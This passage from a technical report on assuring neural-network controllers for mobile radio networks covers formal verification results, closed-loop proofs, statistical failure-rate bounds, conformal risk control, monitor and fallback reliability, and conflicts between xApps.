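The property fails if any pair is feasible and holds if the solver rules out every pair. Splitting the question this way adds no approximation, and it helps because solvers work much better when each copy's action is specified.

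Zangooei and colleagues applied this to Pensieve, Aurora and CMARS. CMARS is the closest to a RAN controller, since it decides how many radio resource blocks a slice gets. Its 19 inputs include signal quality, recent violations of the slice's service target and demand from other slices. They tested four versions of CMARS, with two or three hidden layers of 32 neurons and 15 or 30 possible allocations. Inputs could change by 1 percent of their range. They counted an allocation change of at least 8 units in the 15-unit versions, or 16 in the 30-unit versions, as a violation.

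The three properties were robustness, compensation for a weaker signal, and not taking more capacity when other slices need more. With the mixed-integer solver and a limit of 600 seconds per query, the results were:

| CMARS version | Queries | Proved safe | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, 15 units | 112 | 84 | 28 | 0 |
| Two layers, 30 units | 420 | 416 | 4 | 0 |
| Three layers, 15 units | 112 | 0 | 50 | 62 |
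| Three layers, 30 units | 420 | 377 | 6 | 37 |
| Total | 1,064 | 877 (82%) | 88 (8%) | 99 (9%) |

The 82 percent refers to individual queries, each covering only one pair of actions, and a property fails if even one pair is feasible. The solver refuted at least one query for each property in each version, so none of the four versions satisfied any of the three properties over the whole range tested.

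Some of the counterexamples are severe. In a lightly loaded cell, changing the inputs by at most 0.1 percent of their range made the two-layer, 30-unit version allocate 29 units of capacity instead of 3. In the two-layer, 15-unit version, an input change of at most 1 percent cut the allocation from 9 units to 1 for a slice with half-full queues, many active devices and recent service violations. If that slice carried emergency traffic, it could lose eight ninths of its capacity in one decision because of ordinary measurement noise.

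Robustness isn't a suitable requirement for every controller. A sleep controller has only two actions per cell, so unless it always chooses the same one, a tiny change in load will flip its decision at some point. Engineers would have to exclude a band around that point from the requirement and prevent rapid switching in another way. Robustness and monotonicity also don't make a controller useful, since, as Zangooei and colleagues note, a network that always outputs the same action has both properties.

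Zangooei and colleagues give run times only as plots, on a scale from one second to several hundred. Based on the time limit, a rough estimate is that the 99 undecided queries took at least 16.5 hours if the solver ran them one after another. No solver was best on every version of the network. The SMT solver Marabou refuted 80 queries on the three-layer, 15-unit version, where the mixed-integer solver refuted 50, but the mixed-integer solver did better on the other versions. According to the text, Alpha-Beta-CROWN finished every query on the three-layer, 30-unit version, but the published counts show 44 undecided.

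Smaller networks may be easier to verify. A Pensieve network with about 27,000 parameters left about 45 percent fewer queries undecided than one with about 103,000, and earned nearly the same reward. The CMARS versions have about 2,200 to 3,700 parameters. Ericsson's researchers shrank a link-adaptation network to about 3,500 parameters, which is in the same range, to meet its time budget, so a model small enough for a fast control loop may also be small enough to verify.

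As Pensieve's training continued, some queries that had been safe became unsafe. A proof applies to one set of weights, so engineers have to repeat it for every new version.

**Range of inputs.** For Aurora, all three solvers proved all three properties when each input could vary over the middle 70 percent of its range. Over the full range, Marabou and Alpha-Beta-CROWN ran out of time, and the mixed-integer solver refuted all three properties. Because Aurora has nine inputs, the middle 70 percent of each range covers only 4 percent of all input combinations ($0.7^9 = 0.04$). The excluded part contains every extreme value, and a disaster would push the network's inputs to those extremes. A report of a proof should therefore state the range of each input, which should contain the operating envelope.

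### From single decisions to the closed loop

A controller's action changes what it observes next, so a proof about single decisions does not show how the network will behave over a series of them. Engineers also need a model of the network to prove that. The model is a relation $T(x, x')$ that is true if the network could move from state $x$ to state $x'$ in one step, given the controller's action and some possible user behavior and radio conditions.

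The small network from the hand-worked example can serve again. Let $q$ be the fill level of the emergency queue, which is the input $x_1$. Each step adds at most $d$ of new traffic, and the slice drains the queue in proportion to its share:

$$q' = q + d - 0.4\,a_E$$

Assume that the broadband queue stays at or below 0.2 and that the share is never negative.

**Induction** proves a property for a run of any length by checking a single step. Suppose $d$ is at most 0.1. The interval table showed that the share is at least 0.5 when the queue is between 0.8 and 1, so the slice drains at least 0.2 and the queue falls by at least 0.1. When the queue is below 0.8, it can rise by at most 0.1, so it stays below 0.9. A queue that starts at or below 1 therefore never overflows.

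**Bounded model checking** searches for a failure within a fixed number of steps $k$. Kazak and colleagues write the query as

$$\exists\, x_1, \dots, x_k:\; I(x_1) \,\land\, \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k-1} T(x_i, x_{i+1}) \,\land\, \bigvee_{i=1}^{k} B(x_i)$$

where $I$ marks the possible starting states and $B$ the bad ones. Suppose that $d$ can reach 0.3 and the queue starts at 0.8. In the worst case it goes to 0.90, 0.96, 0.996 and then 1.018. A search that covers three steps finds nothing, and one that covers four finds an overflow. When such a search finds no failure, it has ruled out only failures within $k$ steps.

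Amir and colleagues combined the two methods in whiRL 2.0. The tool alternates between a bounded search for failures and $k$-induction, which looks for $k$ consecutive steps that break the property, starting from any state and not only the expected starting states. If no such sequence exists, the property holds for runs of any length.

They used this to prove that Aurora eventually raises its sending rate if network conditions stay excellent and eventually lowers it if they stay poor. The first proof took a few seconds with $k = 2$, and the second took about 4.5 hours with $k = 5$. The value of $k$ also limits how long "eventually" can be. While conditions stay poor, Aurora must lower its rate at least once in any five consecutive decisions, which an operator could test.

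The running time is discouraging for larger systems, since this Aurora network had only one layer of 48 neurons. Each extra step adds another copy of the network to the query, and Soundrarajan, Fiandrino and colleagues (2025) note in *On AI Verification in Open RAN* that the complexity grows exponentially with the number of steps. A controller with a 100 ms loop makes 600 decisions a minute, so a direct search over even one minute is infeasible.

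**Reachability analysis** computes the set of all states the network could be in after one step, then after two, and so on, and checks whether any set contains a bad state. To keep this manageable, the software usually replaces each set with a slightly larger, simpler one. The excess builds up over time and can cause false alarms. In the queue example, a simple method might use only the proved minimum share of 0.5, while a more exact one uses the network's formula, in which the share rises as the queue fills. Starting from 0.8:

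| Most new traffic per step | Using only the minimum share | Using the network's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | No overflow | No overflow |
| 0.25 | Overflow seems possible at step 5 | Queue stays below 0.925 |
| 0.30 | Overflow seems possible at step 3 | Overflow at step 4 |

In the middle row, the simple method would reject a safe controller.

### The missing model of a live network

The limit on new traffic in this example is invented. For a real network, engineers would have to derive it and describe how signal strength, handovers and redialling respond to each action. Soundrarajan and colleagues consider radio and traffic conditions "very hard to model". Dethise and colleagues say that verifying a controller in its environment is a larger problem than verifying its neural network. According to Lu and colleagues, researchers have made less progress in verifying the neural networks of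 xApps directly than in verifying simplified models of their behaviour. If a model leaves out redialling, for example, engineers can prove that a queue never overflows in the model, but the real queue may still overflow when people redial after an earthquake.

Soundrarajan and colleagues replace proof with a lightweight runtime check. A decision tree predicts a user's slice from that user's measurements, and a mismatch suggests that the controller is behaving inconsistently. The tree's predictions were correct 82 percent of the time for one controller and 91 percent for another. The researchers call this verification, but it is a runtime monitor and gives no guarantee for untested inputs.

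The lack of a faithful model of the communications network is a serious problem for closed-loop proofs, but a much smaller one for proofs about single decisions, which don't need such a model. Zangooei and colleagues point out that a proof about single decisions holds for every input in the range, whatever hidden state or sequence of events produced it. For inputs in the narrow range, the small trained network gives emergency traffic a share of at least 0.5, whether in the laboratory or during an earthquake. But the proof doesn't show that the reported queue lengths are correct, or that half the cell's capacity is enough.

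Engineers can prove that an action filter's output respects the floors and step limits whatever the network proposes, and they don't have to repeat the proof after retraining the network. If a filter had limited CMARS to a change of 3 units per step, the slice that dropped from 9 units to 1 would have kept 6 after that step. For simple limits, proving the filter correct is easier and more useful than proving the neural network safe. Proofs about the network are still useful for problems that a filter doesn't fix, such as a decision that depends on a report that often goes missing.

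Shields and fallback only partly avoid the need for a network model. Engineers can prove without a radio model that the software starts a transfer when heartbeats stop, but look-ahead shields and the switching condition both depend on a model of the network.

A closed-loop proof can still be useful if engineers treat its assumptions as part of the operating envelope and monitor them. In the queue example, the proof holds while new traffic stays at or below 0.1 per step, and it keeps the queue at or below 0.9 after the first step. If new traffic then jumps to 0.3, the most the cell can admit, the queue goes from 0.9 to 0.96, then 0.996, and overflows at the third step. The monitor must therefore detect the change, and the fallback must take control, within two steps. That deadline still depends on a model, but a much simpler one of how much traffic the cell can admit and how fast the slice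 drains it.

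## Bounding the failure rate with statistics

Without an accurate model of the live network, engineers can't prove how often emergency calls will get through. They can instead run many tests and calculate an upper confidence bound, a value that would exceed the true failure rate in a stated share of cases, such as 95 percent, if the whole set of tests were repeated many times.

A comparison between two controllers does not give such a bound. *Enhancing URLLC Resiliency in Open RAN Access Networks via AI* (Arnaz, 2025) reports a learned handover controller with 40 percent fewer failures than traditional methods. An operator that carries emergency calls needs to know the actual failure rate, and a 40 percent cut could take it from 1 in 10 to 6 in 100, or from 1 in 100,000 to 6 in a million.

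### Counting tests without a failure

If each test call fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, all $n$ calls succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05$, which is 2.996. If the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures in the test would have been below 5 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 calls without a failure. At 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the test needs about 460,000 calls.

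A test can also allow $k$ failures. The required number of calls is then $\lambda/p$, where $\lambda$ solves

$$e^{-\lambda}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\frac{\lambda^i}{i!} = 0.05$$

| Failures allowed | Calls needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 200,000 | Chance of passing if it is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 474,000 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 630,000 | 39% | 97% |

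A controller that is only twice as good as required will usually fail the test. Allowing one failure makes the test longer but much less likely to reject a controller that is ten times as good as required.

The operator has to set the number of allowed failures before testing starts. A controller with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 5 percent chance of passing the zero-failure test. If its developers make a trivial change after each failed test and start again, the chance that it passes at least once in ten attempts is 40 percent. Retraining resets the count of clean calls to zero.

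For a failure rate per hour, the bound is 3 divided by the number of hours run without a failure. Showing that a cell has at most one outage a year therefore takes three years without an outage. An xApp that makes ten decisions a second completes 300,000 in 8.3 hours, and if none of them fail, the bound is 1 failure in 100,000 decisions. A failure rate at that bound would still mean 8.6 bad decisions a day.

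Ladkin (2015) points out in *Statistical Assessment of SW* that such claims assume that future inputs follow the same distribution as the tests and that the testers detect every failure. If the test software recognises only half the failures, the bound doubles to $6/n$. Running more of Optus's checks would not have helped, because they covered only ordinary calls.

### Tests that share a cause of failure

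Suppose engineers simulate 3,000 storms with 100 emergency calls in each. That makes 300,000 calls, but one bad decision to keep a cell off could cause every call in a storm to fail. The engineers have then had only 3,000 independent chances to see such a decision. A common approximation for the effective number of tests is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of calls in each run and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two calls in the same run. With $\rho = 0.1$, the 300,000 calls count as about 27,500, and the bound rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 9,200. With $\rho = 1$, they count as 3,000 and the bound is 1 in 1,000.

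A test with no failures gives no information about $\rho$, because every result is the same. Engineers can estimate it from earlier versions that did fail, or they can assume the worst case and count runs instead of calls. Radio failures tend to come one after another. *Towards Ultra-Reliable 6G in-X Subnetworks* (2025) describes a learned controller for factory networks designed specifically to reduce consecutive outages.

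Automated test calls have the same weakness. A hundred fixed test phones that each call every 15 minutes make about 300,000 calls in a month, but all of them come from the same hundred places in one season.

### Why testing cannot show very low rates

Two papers from 1993 argued that no feasible amount of testing can establish the failure rates required of aircraft software, around one in a billion per hour. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

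Repairing each bug as it appears doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining bugs are the rarest and take longest to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from how six programs improved after successive repairs. They estimated that testers would have needed between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find the last bug that had to be repaired to reach the aircraft target.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what an assessor with no prior knowledge should believe after $t_0$ hours without a failure. The probability of surviving another $t$ hours is

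$$P(T > t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 is therefore 50 percent. An assessor who wants a 50 percent chance of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion hours without a failure. Other evidence, such as the developers' record, adds little. For example, if all eight of a team's previous controllers met their target and the assessor knows nothing else, the probability that the ninth will meet its target is only 9/10.

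Many network targets are much easier to test. One outage per cell per year is about 0.0001 an hour, a thousand times the rate below which Butler and Finelli use the term "ultrareliability". The argument does apply to rare failures with wide effects. It would take 300 years of operation without such a failure to show by testing alone that a controller will disable a region's emergency calls at most once a century.

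Slow controllers are easier to test than fast ones if a simulator can run them faster than real time. For the same aircraft-level target and a test time of 0.1 seconds per input, Butler and Finelli calculated that testing would take 1.14 million years for a system with ten inputs a second, but 32 years for one with a single input an hour. A program that decides once an hour which cells to put to sleep is closer to the second case. Butler and Finelli consider these figures optimistic because slower systems usually need more computation for each input.

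Cheaper computing has made long simulations practical since then. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept this but note that the main doubt is then about the test software and whether it can recognise a failure. They also reject the fixed limits that other writers had attributed to them, such as 1 in 10,000, because what tests can show depends on the system and the budget. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

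Even a modest reliability target can require thousands of tests. The protection software at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station passed 5,000 simulated emergencies, which supported a claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000 demands at 99 percent confidence.

### Making failures more common in the tests

Ordinary random testing wastes most of its effort on quiet conditions. Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common and then corrects for having done so:

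$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[x_i \text{ fails}]\,\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the probability of scenario $x$ in real use, and $g(x)$ is its probability in the tests. Each failure is weighted by the ratio $f(x)/g(x)$. An adversarial search such as REGUARD also looks for failures, but it doesn't provide these ratios, so it can't give a failure rate.

Suppose a controller loses emergency calls only when sites A and B are both down. In real use, the sites fail independently, with A down 0.2 percent of the time and B down 0.5 percent, so the true failure probability is 1 in 100,000. The engineers make each site fail in half of the tests. Both sites are then down in a quarter of the tests, and each failure has a weight of 0.00001/0.25 = 0.00004. If 250 of 1,000 tests fail, the estimate is 0.25 × 0.00004, or 1 in 100,000, with a standard error of about 5 percent of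 that value. Ordinary random tests would need about 33 million scenarios for the same precision.

The method can underestimate the failure rate if the controller also fails for a reason the engineers didn't think of. Suppose it loses calls whenever a certain report is missing, which happens in 1 of 10,000 scenarios whatever the state of the two sites. The 1,000 tests have a 90 percent chance of including no such scenario. In that case, the estimate stays at 1 in 100,000 with a small error margin, although the true rate is 11 times as high.

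*When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling* (2025) applies importance sampling to congestion in networks of queues, where a service contract might allow a queue to exceed its limit with a probability of 0.00001. The traditional approach assigns one weight to the queue's whole history between two moments when it is empty. This weight is calculated by multiplying one factor for each step, so after 100 steps it is nearly 14,000 if every factor is 1.1, and 0.00003 if every factor is 0.9. A few histories can then dominate the estimate. The paper instead uses machine learning to weight individual states of the queue, and reports smaller errors than the traditional approach.

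### Splitting a rare failure into stages

If a failure builds up gradually, engineers can estimate the probability of each stage separately. With levels $L_1$ to $L_K$, where $L_K$ is the failure itself, the probability is

$$p = P(L_1)\,P(L_2 \mid L_1)\cdots P(L_K \mid L_{K-1})$$

The emergency queue from the discussion of fallback has a limit of 100 kB. To estimate how often it overflows, the engineers simulate a busy hour 1,000 times and, whenever a run's queue first reaches 20 kB, save the state of that run. They start 1,000 new runs from the saved states, with fresh random traffic, and record which reach 40 kB. They repeat this for 60, 80 and 100 kB. If a tenth of the runs reach the next level each time, the probability of an overflow is $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000 busy hours.

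This takes 5,000 runs, many of them short, and gives a standard error of roughly 21 percent if the runs within each stage are close to independent. Ordinary simulation would need about 2.2 million runs to match that, and 5,000 ordinary runs would have a 5 percent chance of producing any overflow.

Splitting finds only failures that pass through the chosen levels. In the Optus outage, emergency calls failed without any build-up of traffic, so a simulation split by queue length would have placed the network far from failure. The runs in later stages are also not independent. If only three runs reach 80 kB, all 1,000 runs of the last stage start from those three states, and the error is much larger than it would be with 1,000 independent runs.

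### Estimating long delays from shorter ones

Extreme value theory estimates the frequency of delays that are too rare to measure. For many kinds of data, the amount by which values exceed a high threshold $u$ approximately follows one family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution. The probability of a delay $D$ above $x$ is then

$$P(D > x) \approx P(D > u)\left(1 + \xi\,\frac{x-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

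The scale $\sigma$ and shape $\xi$ come from the measured delays above $u$. For $\xi = 0$, the bracket with its exponent becomes $e^{-(x-u)/\sigma}$.

Mission-critical voice has 65 ms for its path through the RAN. Suppose 1 percent of packets take longer than 25 ms and $\sigma$ is 5 ms. The estimated share of packets over 65 ms depends heavily on $\xi$:

| Shape $\xi$ | Estimated share of packets over 65 ms |
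|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1 in a billion |
| 0 | 3 in a million |
| 0.1 | 28 in a million |
| 0.2 | 84 in a million |

A sample of 10,000 packets contains about 100 above the threshold, which is enough to estimate $\xi$ only to within about ±0.2. The data could therefore fit any row of the table. Engineers need a sample with many more long delays, and they should report the range of answers as well as the best fit.

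*Fast Transmission Control Adaptation for URLLC via Channel Knowledge Map and Meta-Learning* (2025) lists extreme value theory among the tools for calculating how often a packet misses its deadline. *Ultra-High Reliability by Predictive Interference Management Using Extreme Value Theory* (2025) applies the theory to interference, fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the strongest interference and a different model to the rest. The network can then reserve enough capacity in advance for a reliability target of 99.999 percent.

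The extrapolation assumes that very long delays have the same causes as moderately long ones. Measurements of queueing delay in a working cell give no information about a caller's two-minute wait when the only nearby cell is in sleep mode.

### Conformal prediction and risk control

Conformal prediction puts error margins around a model's output without assuming anything about how the model works. Suppose a controller forecasts a cell's load, and engineers have 99 past forecasts that were not used for training. They sort the errors by size and find that the 90th smallest is 12 percentage points. They then give the next forecast a margin of 12 points either way.

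The range contains the true load with a probability of at least 90 percent. When ranked with the 99 old errors, the new error is equally likely to take any position from 1 to 100, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest. A cautious controller would put a cell to sleep only if its neighbours could carry the load at the top of the range. The guarantee holds even if the forecasts are poor, but the range may then be so wide that the controller never puts a cell to sleep.

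The argument about ranks requires exchangeable data, meaning that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. *Conformal Calibration* (Simeone, Park and Zecchin, 2025) uses exchangeability to define a network's nominal conditions. An evacuation after 99 quiet evenings is not exchangeable with them.

Conformal risk control extends the method from error margins to other kinds of loss. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, adjust a setting $\lambda$ for which higher values are more cautious, such as the capacity held in reserve for emergency calls. If the loss is 1 for a failed call and 0 otherwise, their rule chooses the smallest $\lambda$ that satisfies

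$$\frac{k(\lambda) + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

where $k(\lambda)$ is the number of the $n$ calibration calls that would have failed with that reserve. The next call then fails with a probability of at most $\alpha$. For $\alpha$ = 1 in 100,000, the rule needs at least 99,999 calls even if none of them fails.

That is a third of the 300,000 calls in the earlier test, but the guarantee is weaker. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, the probability is an average over both the calibration data and the next call. Some calibration sets produce a reserve that is too small, and others offset this with one that is larger than necessary. An operator with one calibration set can't tell which kind it has. After 99,999 clean calls, the ordinary 95 percent bound is still 3 in 100,000.

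The guarantee also averages over types of call. *Type-Safe Decision Frameworks for Agentic 5G Control* (2026) applies risk control to AI agents that manage a 5G network, limiting how often an agent acts and is wrong, with a separate guarantee for each type of decision. For a separate guarantee on emergency calls, an operator would similarly need a calibration set of those calls alone. A cell with one emergency call a day would take 274 years to collect 99,999 of them.

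Risk control has another condition, which is that a more cautious setting must never increase the loss. Waking more cells seems cautious, but they may interfere with one another and cause calls to fail. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee can then break down almost completely. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives a weaker guarantee for this case. With $m$ candidate settings, the loss can exceed the target by an amount of the order of

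$$\sqrt{\frac{\log m}{n}}$$

For 20 settings and 100,000 calls this is about 0.005, or 500 times a target of 1 in 100,000.

Learn-then-test avoids that condition by testing every candidate setting and keeping those that pass. Testing many settings increases the chance that a bad one passes by luck, so each must meet a stricter standard. If an operator tests 20 settings and wants at most a 5 percent chance of accepting any bad one, each needs about 600,000 clean calls instead of 300,000.

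Simeone and colleagues illustrate the method with a learned scheduler, choosing settings for fairness and transmit power that keep the average delay of high-priority users below a limit. With the data available, the basic method found no acceptable settings for limits below 7 ms. An adaptive version, which drops poor candidates early and uses the remaining tests on better ones, did find acceptable settings below 7 ms.

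Sometimes the network's limits determine the size of the prediction set. For example, a base station may have time to try only four of its beams. Once a set has been chosen under such a limit, *Post-Hoc Conformal Prediction for Reliable Wireless Communications* (2026) estimates how often such a set misses the correct answer.

### When live conditions differ from the tests

The bounds so far assume that live conditions follow the same distribution as the tests. The total variation distance measures how far they depart from it. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines it as the largest difference in the probability of any event $A$:

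$$\text{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

Let $P$ describe the tests and $Q$ live use. A failed call is one possible event, so

$$Q(\text{failure}) \le P(\text{failure}) + \text{TV}(P,Q)$$

If testing puts the failure rate at no more than 0.00001 and the distance between test and live conditions is 0.01, the bound on the live failure rate is 0.01001, or about 1 percent. A million more tests without a failure would reduce only the 0.00001. For example, 1 percent of live calls might take place while a neighbouring site is down, a condition that no test included. The controller might handle all of these calls or none of them, and the tests provide no evidence either way.

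Conformal guarantees weaken by the same amount. Giving more weight to calibration data that resemble current conditions can limit the loss, and *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves a bound for such weighted data. But weighting recent data more heavily reduces the effective number of examples, which is a serious drawback when failures are rare.

Engineers also can't easily measure the distance. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls estimating it "impractical" without knowing both probability densities. Even a simple check for untested conditions requires many live calls. If engineers examine $n$ independent live calls and find all of them in tested conditions, the share of calls outside those conditions could still be as high as $3/n$, by the rule of three. Showing that this share is below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 calls.

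A limit on how much likelier any condition can become gives a more useful bound. If no condition $x$ is more than $W$ times likelier in use than in the tests, and the controller's failure rate in each condition stays the same, then

$$Q(\text{failure}) = \sum_x P(x)\,\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,P(\text{failure} \mid x) \le W \cdot P(\text{failure})$$

With $W = 20$, a bound of 1 in 100,000 becomes 1 in 5,000. The formula does not cover conditions missing from the tests, because their ratio is infinite.

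Engineers can keep $W$ small by choosing how often they test each condition. Suppose a site has failed in 0.1 percent of test calls, but in 2 percent of live calls after a storm. The ratio is then 20. If the engineers run half of the tests with a failed site and half without, neither condition can be more than twice as likely in live use as in the tests. The bound of 1 in 100,000 then rises to at most 1 in 50,000 for any mix of the two conditions, provided the tests within each half are realistic.

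Engineers who know the ratios $Q(x)/P(x)$ can use them to reweight the calibration data. *Calibrating Wireless AI via Meta-Learned Context-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2025) estimates the ratios by training a classifier to tell apart data collected under different network conditions. At runtime, the method needs only a description of the current conditions, such as users' location and speed.

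One test of reweighted conformal prediction used an xApp that identifies which of four types of traffic a user is producing. The calibration data came from moving vehicles in mixed areas, and the test data came from stationary users in residential areas. Ordinary conformal prediction missed its target error rate. The reweighted version met it, and at a 10 percent target it gave an average of 1.26 candidate types per user. In a separate radio simulation with bursts of interference, ordinary conformal prediction was wrong 15.1 percent of the time with a target of 10 percent.

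The reweighted guarantee weakens as the estimated ratios become less accurate. A classifier trained on vehicles and pedestrians has no basis for estimating how common each condition will be after an earthquake.

Simeone and colleagues also describe an online method that makes no assumption about the data. After each step it compares the measured loss $R_t$ with the target $\alpha$ and adjusts the threshold that controls caution:

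$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t - \eta\,(R_t - \alpha)$$

A lower $\lambda$ makes the controller more cautious, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The method keeps the long-run average loss close to the target, but it does not limit the loss at any particular time. With ten decisions a second and a target of 0.1 percent, the controller could meet its daily average and still fail for 86 seconds in a row during an emergency.

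### Controller, monitor and fallback together

A controller's unsafe proposal leads to a failure only if the monitor misses it. Each switch to conventional logic adds a second risk, since the fallback may not work. The combined failure rate is approximately

$$r = r_u\,m + r_s\,q$$

where $r_u$ is the rate of unsafe proposals, $m$ the share that the monitor misses, $r_s$ the rate of switches and $q$ the probability that a switch fails. Suppose the controller makes 0.001 unsafe proposals an hour and the monitor misses 1 percent. The network switches to conventional logic 0.01 times an hour, mostly because of false alarms, and 0.1 percent of switches fail. Both terms are then 0.00001, and the total is 0.00002 failures an hour, or about 0.18 a year. An operator with 500 such controllers would expect about 88 failures a year.

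Small changes in the assumptions have large effects:

| Case | Missed proposals, per hour | Failed switches, per hour | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures above | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.18 |
| Monitor misses 30% | 0.0003 | 0.00001 | 2.7 |
| More sensitive monitor: misses 0.5%, but 0.05 switches an hour | 0.000005 | 0.00005 | 0.48 |
| 5% of switches happen in disasters, when 10% of them fail | 0.00001 | 0.00006 | 0.61 |

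The more sensitive monitor misses half as many unsafe proposals but nearly triples the total failure rate, because it raises more false alarms and each one triggers a fallback that sometimes fails.

Testing the parts separately takes much less time than testing the whole. Showing a combined failure rate of 0.00002 an hour directly would take 150,000 hours, or 17 years, without a failure. To test the parts, the engineers need about 3,000 hours without an unsafe proposal, 300 unsafe proposals that the monitor catches and 3,000 successful switches, plus a measured rate of switching. If each of these four figures has 95 percent confidence, the confidence that all four hold may be only 80 percent. Raising it to 95 percent takes nearly 50 percent more tests of each part.

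Finding 300 unsafe proposals is harder, since a controller that passes its own test produces none in 3,000 hours. Engineers therefore have to create them artificially, and artificial faults may be easier for the monitor to detect than real ones. Suppose 3 percent of the test conditions are unfamiliar, and the monitor misses 30 percent of unsafe proposals in those conditions and 0.1 percent in the rest, for an average of 1 percent. If the controller makes unsafe proposals only in the unfamiliar conditions, the monitor misses 30 percent of the real ones, and the total failure rate is about 15 times higher.

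Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, a separately written program is more likely to fail on it too. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Testing may not reveal the dependence either. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, two would fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Suppose two actually fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure, yet the true risk for a three-version system would be hundreds of times higher than the risk calculated by assuming independence. Engineers should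 therefore measure how often the monitor misses failures in the conditions that make this controller fail, including those that a scenario search has found.

One kind of design avoids the problem of shared hard inputs. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a pair of channels in which one is complex and the other is simple enough that it may contain no faults at all. The probability that both fail is then at most

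$$P(\text{complex channel fails}) \times P(\text{simple channel has any fault})$$

An action filter that enforces a minimum share for the emergency slice might qualify as the simple channel. If the controller proposes too small a share in 1 of 10,000 decisions, and engineers put the chance of any fault in the filter at 1 percent, the probability that the controller proposes too small a share and the filter has a fault is 1 in a million per decision. The two probabilities can be multiplied even when some inputs are hard, because whether the filter has a fault doesn't depend on the input. But the 1 percent is a judgement, which a formal proof of the filter can support, and the 1 in a million is an average over the uncertainty about whether the filter has a fault. If it has one, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 10,000.

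## When several controllers act on the same network

A controller's test results hold only while the network behaves as it did in the tests, and a second controller can change that behaviour. For example, an energy-saving controller may have passed tests on two years of recorded traffic, but those recordings contain none of the load patterns that appear once a new load balancer starts moving users between the same cells. The two controllers can therefore fail when they run together, even if each passed all its tests alone.

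The problem grows as operators add applications. *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (Wadud, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 106 papers, cites a count of more than 50 independent vendors building xApps and rApps. A vendor can't test its application against a competitor's product it has never seen.

### Types of conflict

In a direct conflict, two controllers set the same parameter to different values. For example, a load balancer lowers a handover offset to move users out of a crowded cell, and a second controller then raises the same offset to stop phones from switching too early. The second command replaces the first, so the load in the crowded cell doesn't fall and the load balancer repeats its command in the next cycle.

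In an indirect conflict, the controllers set different parameters that affect the same cell. Antenna tilt and the handover offset both shift the boundary at which phones change cells, so handovers can fail when one controller adjusts the tilt and another adjusts the offset.

O-RAN's specifications also define implicit conflicts, which are side effects that nobody has recorded as possible. In an example from Wadud and colleagues, an energy-saving controller switches off one of a cell's carriers (frequency bands). Throughput falls, and the controller responsible for service quality has no information about the cause.

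Conflicts between controllers can turn into loops. Suppose a load balancer makes phones leave a busy cell earlier, and more of them lose their connection during the handover. A second controller responds by making handovers stricter, which keeps phones in the busy cell, so the load balancer again makes them leave earlier.

### A sleeping cell and a load balancer

In the following example, which uses invented numbers, the controllers share no parameter. Three neighbouring cells can each carry 20 emergency and responder connections, not counting ordinary traffic, which gives way to those connections. A sleeping cell takes two minutes to wake. The energy saver may put a cell to sleep if the neighbour that takes over its users still has room for a surge of eight connections. The load balancer evens out the load every five minutes.

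| Time | Event | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | All cells are awake | 2 | 9 | 17 |
| 0:00 | The energy saver moves cell 1's users to cell 2 and puts cell 1 to sleep | Asleep | 11 | 17 |
| 5:00 | The load balancer moves three users from cell 3 to cell 2 | Asleep | 14 | 14 |
| 6:00 | A road accident adds eight connections, and the energy saver orders cell 1 to wake | Waking | 22 | 14 |
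| 8:00 | Cell 1 is awake and takes over the users nearest to it | 10 | 12 | 14 |

For two minutes, cell 2 has two more connections than it can carry. Priority rules don't help, because all 22 have emergency priority.

Either controller would have handled the accident without the other. Cell 2 would have had 19 connections after the accident without the load balancer, and cell 1 would have been awake and nearly empty without the energy saver.

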